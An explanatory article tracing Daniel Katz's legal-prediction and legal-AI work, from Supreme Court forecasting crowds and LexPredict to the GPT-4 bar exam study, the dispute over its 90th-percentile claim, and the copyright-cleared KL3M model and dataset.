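The simple majority beat always guessing "reverse" by only about eight cases in 425. The crowd became much more useful once the researchers picked out its good forecasters. The best combination used the 22 top-ranked players who had already predicted at least five cases and weighted each by e^(−0.1 × rank), so the top player counted about eight times as much as the twenty-second.

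Nobody in 2011 could have known which combination would turn out best, so the winner's 80.8 percent score probably overstates how well it would do on new cases. If 277,201 people each guessed 425 cases by tossing a coin, the luckiest would probably get about 61 percent right. Luck has less effect among the crowd combinations, because many of them are nearly identical.

Katz and colleagues dealt with this by reporting results for all the combinations. They imagined a contest in which thousands of teams each made slightly different but reasonable choices, and asked how the teams would have done overall. The average combination was about 74 percent accurate, 9.5 percentage points better than always guessing "reverse". All but eight beat that rule, and those eight relied on two players with no way to break a tie. A team that took the ten best players with at least ten cases each would have been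 among the strong performers.

About 74 percent is therefore a fairer estimate than 80.8 percent of the accuracy a sensible forecaster could have achieved. It still comes from a single set of 425 cases, no matter how many combinations the researchers tried on them. Katz and colleagues also concluded that crowds outperform the best-studied algorithms, but the algorithms' accuracy of roughly 70 percent was measured over different periods. Testing that claim properly would require comparing the crowd and the random forest on the same cases. In their other 2017 paper, they expected the best results to come from blending experts, crowds and algorithms.

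### Prediction without reasons

A model can predict that a court will reverse a decision without giving a legal reason for it to do so. In *Prediction, Persuasion, and the Jurisprudence of Behaviorism*, Pasquale and Cashwell (2018) argue that this kind of research treats judges as the psychologist B.F. Skinner treated behavior, as a black box that turns inputs into outputs. In their view, the meaning of the arguments and the judge's duty to give reasons are what matter in law, and a statistical model captures neither.

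Pasquale and Cashwell mainly criticized a 2016 study by Nikolaos Aletras and others, which reported 79 percent accuracy in predicting decisions of the European Court of Human Rights. The study used the summary of the facts that the court itself publishes in its judgment. Judges can choose which facts to emphasize once they know how they will rule, so Pasquale and Cashwell objected to calling the result a prediction at all. This criticism applies much less to the Supreme Court model, which uses past votes and coded facts about a case rather than the text of the decision.

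They also warned that a program with enough variables will find meaningless correlations, like the close match between Maine's divorce rate and American margarine consumption. Testing on later cases is a good safeguard because an accidental pattern is unlikely to keep working for decades. But even a reliable pattern, such as a justice regularly voting against one kind of litigant, can help a forecaster without being a good legal reason for the next such vote.

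In 2013 Katz distinguished prediction from causal explanation, giving the example that Amazon can recommend books without a theory of why people like them. He thought knowing the causes was helpful but often unnecessary. The stated aims of the 2017 model were to work for any term, to perform consistently and to use only information available beforehand. A client deciding whether to settle can reasonably use such a forecast without knowing exactly why it works. It would be much less useful to a lawyer choosing an argument, because the model's features do not include the quality of the arguments.

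Pasquale and Cashwell's concerns about how people would use predictions are harder to answer, and better accuracy could make some of the problems they describe worse. If judges are biased against a certain kind of valid claim, an accurate model will predict that these claims will lose, lawyers will stop bringing them, and the judges will have fewer chances to correct their mistake. Courts might also use predictions to decide which cases to hear first, and richer litigants could buy better forecasts. Pasquale and Cashwell wanted all parties to have access to important prediction tools, and they wanted anyone using one in a lawsuit to tell the judge and the other side.

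Katz, Bommarito and Blackman published the code and data for their Supreme Court model, which partly addresses the concern about access. In his 2013 article, Katz wrote that "it only matters what the relevant market will embrace", which is a forecast about adoption and does not answer the objection to using such tools at all.

### LexPredict

Katz and Bommarito founded LexPredict in 2013 as a technology and consulting company for law firms and corporate legal departments. The company developed software for reviewing legal bills, assessing cases and analyzing contracts, according to ABA Journal's *Legal tech company Elevate Services acquires data analysis company LexPredict*. All three researchers on the FantasySCOTUS study listed LexPredict among their affiliations, so they had a commercial as well as an academic interest in legal prediction.

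LexPredict released some of its software as open source. *LexNLP* (2018) describes a Python package that turns legal and regulatory text into data. The package can, for example, divide a document into parts such as sentences and extract particular kinds of information. Its developers thought lawyers could have made more use of language-processing software.

For example, a lease might say, "Acme Inc. shall pay $4,000 a month from March 1, 2018, and may end this lease on 60 days' notice." A program that treats every period as the end of a sentence would split the clause after "Inc.", so segmentation for legal text has to recognize such abbreviations. Extraction then records the company, the amount, the date and the notice period as separate items. A business with thousands of leases could use these items to list those it can end within 90 days. A lawyer would still have to decide whether the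 notice provision was valid.

On November 14, 2018, Elevate, a company that sells consulting, technology and legal services, announced that it had bought LexPredict. The companies did not disclose the price. They had already worked together for more than a year for the technology company Cisco, analyzing contracts and checking the legal affairs of businesses it might buy. Elevate (2018) said the purpose was to use AI to make this work faster and more accurate, but gave no figures for either improvement. The published accuracy scores for the Supreme Court studies don't measure performance on this work, because predicting a justice's vote is a different task from finding a clause in a contract.

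Katz, who was LexPredict's chief strategy officer, said joining Elevate was the most effective way to bring LexPredict's products to market quickly. The companies planned tools to check whether law firms' bills followed clients' rules and to predict the cost of lawsuits and deals. Both uses were similar to those in his 2013 article. Elevate also promised to continue LexPredict's open-source approach. Katz and Bommarito later started another company, 273 Ventures.

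## Language models, the bar exam and 273 Ventures

LexPredict's software picked out specific items in legal documents, such as dates and amounts. Large language models, which are trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, can do a wider range of tasks, including answering questions and drafting documents. Katz has helped test these models on legal tasks since 2021, and his current company builds them.

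### LexGLUE

Legal technology companies often claimed that their language software performed well, but almost nobody had checked independently. *LexGLUE* (Chalkidis, Jana and colleagues, 2021) introduced a common set of public tests. Katz, Bommarito and Dirk Hartung were among its seven authors, and the conference version followed in 2022.

LexGLUE combines seven English datasets. In one test, a program reads a sentence from a website's terms of service and decides whether it may be unfair under EU consumer law. In another, the summary of an earlier ruling cited in an American court decision is hidden, and the program picks the right summary from five. In other tests, the program sorts contract provisions, EU laws and Supreme Court opinions by topic. In all but one dataset, the program trains on older documents and is tested on newer ones, much as Katz's Supreme Court model was.

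In two of the tests, a model uses the facts of human rights cases to predict which rights a state violated or allegedly violated. Pasquale and Cashwell had criticized the 2016 study by Nikolaos Aletras, who also worked on LexGLUE, for this kind of prediction.

Chalkidis and colleagues found that models trained on legal text consistently did better than general ones. Those models were small, and most could read only about a page at a time. In an interview for Stanford Law School's *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2023), however, Pablo Arredondo, a co-founder of the legal AI company Casetext, said that GPT-4, a much larger general model from OpenAI, outperformed smaller models tuned for law.

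### GPT-3.5 and the multiple-choice questions

Most American states require new lawyers to pass a bar exam, and many use the Uniform Bar Exam, which has 400 points. Half of the points come from 200 multiple-choice questions. In one published sample question, a man sues a railroad after a train hits his car. A neighbor who was not there offers to testify that trains always sound their whistle at that crossing. The candidate must choose whether the court should admit the testimony, and why.

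In December 2022, Bommarito and Katz gave GPT-3.5, then OpenAI's latest model, a full multiple-choice practice bar exam for their paper *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* (2022). They tried seven ways of asking the questions, and asking the model to rank its top three answers worked best. With the best prompt and settings, its first choice was correct 50.3 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing and an average of 68 percent for students.

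The model ranked the correct answer among its top two choices 71 percent of the time and among its top three 88 percent, compared with 50 and 75 percent by chance. Bommarito and Katz thought some of its mistakes might be due to confusing questions as well as gaps in knowledge. When they trained it further on 200 practice questions, it performed worse.

Katz and Michael Bommarito had not expected GPT-3.5 to do as well on the bar exam as it did, and wrote that a model might pass within "0-18 months". They based this partly on anecdotal evidence about GPT-4, which OpenAI released about three months after their paper.

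### GPT-4 and the whole exam

Katz and Bommarito tested an early version of GPT-4 with Arredondo and Shang Gao, also of Casetext. This time they included the written parts of the exam. The multiple-choice questions were official ones from past exams, and the written questions came from the July 2022 exam. They posted a draft in March 2023, and the final version, *GPT-4 passes the bar exam* (Katz, Bommarito and colleagues, 2024), appeared in a journal issue on complexity science and law.

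| Part of the exam | Points available | GPT-4 | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 multiple-choice questions | 200 | 157 | 116 |
| 6 essay questions | 120 | 84 | 60 |
| 2 practical drafting tasks | 80 | 56 | 37 |
| Total | 400 | 297 | 213 |

The tests were zero-shot, meaning the researchers gave no worked examples. But they made the written questions easier to handle by submitting each subquestion separately and lightly rewording the essay questions. Both models gave more detailed essay answers this way. A human candidate gets all the subquestions at once and has to divide the time among them.

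A model could also score well by having seen the questions during training. OpenAI keeps its training data secret, so Katz and colleagues had to rely on the company to check. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes searching the training text for three random 50-character strings from each question. OpenAI found no matches for the bar exam. The search could miss a reworded question, and OpenAI did not explicitly check the smaller dataset used in the last stage of training. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025), a later study of legal reasoning on the multiple-choice exam, objects that outsiders cannot verify the result.

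GPT-4 answered 75.7 percent of the multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 49.2 percent for ChatGPT and 68.0 percent for students. The article reports GPT-4's gain over ChatGPT as a "26% increase", but the difference is 26.5 percentage points, or about 54 percent more correct answers. GPT-4 did best in contracts, at 88.1 percent, and scored below the student average in torts and constitutional law.

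In the drafting tasks, candidates must work only from the documents provided, which may contradict real law. One task involved a marriage with links to two fictional states, Franklin and Columbia. GPT-4 correctly concluded that Columbia's law would probably govern an annulment, while ChatGPT got this wrong. Katz and colleagues had expected GPT-4 to find these tasks harder than the essays, but it averaged 4.2 out of 6 on both. Its lowest essay score was 3.5, in civil procedure. It also made mistakes in dividing the assets of an invalid trust and in applying the rule against perpetuities, a notoriously difficult part of property law.

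Two of the researchers, a tenured law professor and a licensed attorney, graded the written answers. They compared these answers with good ones published by state bars and asked other lawyers to check a sample. They acknowledged that they could not reproduce the official grading process and published the answers so readers could judge for themselves.

The researchers also had commercial interests in the subject. LawSites (2023) reported that GPT-4 powered CoCounsel, Casetext's new legal assistant. The published article lists 273 Ventures, Katz and Bommarito's company, among the authors' affiliations. These interests matter most for the written grades, which involved the most judgment.

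Even so, GPT-4 passed comfortably. The pass mark ranges from 260 in states such as Alabama and Minnesota to 273 in Arizona, and is 266 in New York and Illinois. With 157 points from multiple choice, GPT-4 needed 116 of the 200 written points to pass in Arizona. On the researchers' conversion, that is an average grade of about 3.5, so GPT-4 would have failed there only if the researchers had graded its answers about 0.7 too high on average. The conversion adds some uncertainty, because it treats 4.2 out of 6 as 70 percent of the points, while real examiners scale written grades to match the multiple-choice scores.

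### The 90th percentile

Much of the publicity concerned how GPT-4 compared with human candidates. OpenAI wrote that its score was "around the top 10% of test takers", but did not explain how it had calculated this. Katz and colleagues wrote in a footnote to their March 2023 draft that the score was "approaching the 90th percentile", based on a chart from a recent exam. An Illinois Tech press release, *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2023), and a Casetext post on JD Supra repeated the figure without the word "approaching". The main text of the 2024 article gives no percentile for the whole exam.

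Eric Martínez, then a doctoral student at MIT, traced the figure to a chart for the Illinois bar exam of February 2019. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (Martínez, 2024), he pointed out that most people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July. They tend to score lower, so the same score ranks higher among them. He estimated how GPT-4 would rank in other groups:

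| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates, Illinois | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates, Illinois | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The first two rows come from published charts. For first-time candidates, Martínez had only an average score and pass rates, so he assumed that scores follow a bell curve:

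1. First-time candidates average 143.8 on the multiple-choice half. The written half is scaled to match, so their average total is about 287.6.
2. New York's pass mark and pass rate indicate how widely the totals spread around that average. A standard deviation of about 35 points fits his results.
3. OpenAI reported a score of 298, one point higher than the article did. That is (298 − 287.6) / 35, or about 0.3 standard deviations above average, which is the 62nd percentile.
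4. About 31 percent of first-time candidates would score below 270, the commonest pass mark. Among the rest, GPT-4 would beat (0.62 − 0.31) / (1 − 0.31), or about 45 percent.

Martínez's abstract gives the 48th percentile instead of the 45th for candidates who passed, but in his own conversion table the 48th percentile corresponds to a score of 300. His 15th percentile for the written parts is also probably somewhat low, because he excluded everyone with a written score below 135, although some of them would have passed by doing well on multiple choice.

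Katz and Bommarito stood by the 90th-percentile figure when Reuters asked them about an earlier version of the critique for *Stellar or so-so?* (2023). They called the figure conservative because they had excluded GPT-4's high essay scores and used results from before the pandemic, which they thought had set students back. They also promised to correct misunderstandings in the final paper, and noted that nobody publishes complete national score distributions.

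Their reply does not address the main problem, the number of repeat candidates in February. In the Illinois charts Martínez used, a score of 300 is at the 90th percentile in February but only the 70th in July. His estimate of the 62nd percentile is more useful for comparing GPT-4 with new law graduates, though it depends on his assumptions about the spread of scores.

Martínez also tested the score by running the multiple-choice exam 50 times, and got 75.6 percent, almost exactly the original result. The score fell to 70.9 percent when the prompt simply asked for an answer, and rose to 79.5 percent with a detailed prompt that included worked examples.

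Martínez had more doubts about the written grades. Official graders use a detailed scoring guide, receive training and practise on a shared set of 30 essays without knowing who wrote them. Katz and his colleagues reported no scoring guide or such training, and their two main graders knew which model had written each answer. Martínez calculated that taking nine points off GPT-4's written score would drop it from the 42nd to the 24th percentile of first-time candidates on the written half. But he agreed that the grades would have to be "wildly inaccurate" to turn the pass into a fail.

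### From the exam to legal work

Neither the score nor the percentile shows that GPT-4 could do a lawyer's job. The exam covers general legal principles, and answering multiple-choice questions is not part of a lawyer's daily work. Martínez thought the written parts were closer to real legal work, and GPT-4 ranked lower on those. He also compared GPT-4 to someone taking an open-book exam, because it had learned from so much text.

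Katz and colleagues also warned that GPT-4 could invent sources, misread facts or break ethical rules. They wanted a person to check its work, or some similar safeguard, for the foreseeable future. Arredondo likewise said that GPT-4 alone was not good enough for professional use, although he thought products built on it could be. According to the press release, however, the exam result proved that an AI program could perform complex legal tasks at least as well as people.

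The models of the time performed less well on other legal tests. *ChatGPT may Pass the Bar Exam soon, but has a Long Way to Go for the LexGLUE benchmark* (2023) reports tests of ChatGPT on samples of up to 1,000 examples from each LexGLUE dataset.

These results are now mainly of historical interest, because developers have released much stronger models since 2023. GPT-4's mistakes on trusts or civil procedure do not indicate how a model would do in 2026. It is still hard to judge legal work from an exam, because even a higher score would not show how often a model misses a client's deadline or cites a nonexistent case.

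### 273 Ventures and KL3M

Katz and Bommarito founded 273 Ventures around 2022, with Bommarito as chief executive and Katz as chief strategy officer. In August 2023 the company released the Kelvin Legal DataPack, a collection of legal text for training models. According to Legal IT Insider's *273 Ventures launches first large-scale legal dataset for building compliant AI models*, the founders expected law firms to combine it with their own documents and build their own models.

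The company released its own model, KL3M (pronounced "Clem"), in February 2024. It was an attempt to train a language model without copyrighted material. OpenAI had told the British House of Lords that this was impossible for the leading models of the time. Katz told VentureBeat that he and his colleagues had not been sure they could do it, but thought it might be possible in law, finance and regulation, where many documents are free of copyright. They trained KL3M on US government publications, old legal filings and other sources.

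In March 2024 KL3M became the first large language model certified by Fairly Trained, a non-profit that checks whether developers had the right to use their training data. 273 Ventures advertised the model for tasks such as drafting contract clauses and invoices, and Katz said several law firms were already using it.

However, even the larger version of KL3M was small, with 1.7 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. In the company's own tests, it predicted legal text and encyclopedia entries better than ten other models, including a version of GPT-2, a model from 2019. These results are good evidence that a small model can learn legal language from unproblematic sources. OpenAI's statement was about the leading models, so the results do not refute it.

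The founders later made their training text freely available. *The KL3M Data Project* (Bommarito, Bommarito and Katz, 2025) describes a collection of more than 132 million documents from 16 sources. The founders' co-author, Jillian Bommarito, works with them at the ALEA Institute, a non-profit research group. Bucerius Law School's *KL3M Dataset Paper Release* gives the total as more than 1.3 trillion tokens, the words and parts of words that models process.

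To select documents, the project considers two legal risks:

- **Copyright.** Many developers rely on fair use, an American rule that allows some copying without permission. But fair use is a defense that a court weighs case by case, and other countries have different rules. The project therefore looks for text that is in the public domain or that the owner has licensed for such use.
- **Contract.** A website's terms or a document's license may forbid automated copying, commercial use or AI training. Breaking those terms could lead to a lawsuit even if copyright law allows the copying.

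Bommarito and colleagues left Wikipedia out of their training data, even though it is free to read. Its license lets people reuse articles if they credit the source and share adapted versions on the same terms. When they asked how this applied to language models, the Wikimedia Foundation answered that a general notice to customers would not be enough. A model blends millions of documents, so its developer can hardly tell which articles contributed to a particular answer. Bommarito and colleagues acknowledged that the foundation's interpretation was not the last word.

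The collection includes open-access material under permissive licenses, which Bommarito and colleagues note usually require credit too. Leaving out Wikipedia avoids the added duty to share on the same terms, but a developer who uses permissively licensed text may still have to work out how to give credit.

They expected the law to stay unclear for years, and so far it has. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*, a November 2026 article in The Rio Times, reports that two California judges ruled for AI companies on fair use in June 2025. In September 2026 a federal appeals court ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which had used a rival's case summaries to train a legal search tool, but the court distinguished that tool from generative AI.

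Bommarito and colleagues also object on moral grounds to companies taking work without consent or payment and using it to build systems that may put its creators out of work. They suggest that licensing could pay creators without stopping progress, and they doubt OpenAI's warning that America would lose the AI race to China without fair use. Katz and Michael Bommarito had a business interest in this position because they had sold legally safe data to law firms, though giving the collection away makes that interest less direct.

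### Access to legal services and AI agents

Katz has worried more that lawyers will fail to learn these tools than that the tools will replace them. In the 2023 press release, he said lawyers who worked out how to use the tools would benefit, and predicted a "major increase in potential capacity". He hoped this would extend legal services to people who cannot afford a lawyer. The bar exam study did not test whether it would, and lawyers who work faster could take on more clients at the same price instead of charging less.

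His work in 2025 and 2026, including the book *Agentic AI in Law and Finance*, has extended to AI agents. An agent is a language model set up to plan a task, carry out the steps and check its progress. In 2023, Arredondo gave the example of an agent that looks for supporting testimony in a deposition, then searches the other side's written answers for more.

Agents make it harder to arrange the human checking that Katz and colleagues called for in 2024. A lawyer can compare a single answer with its source fairly quickly. But if an agent misreads a deposition in its first step, every later search may be based on that mistake, and a lawyer who reads only the finished memo could easily miss it.
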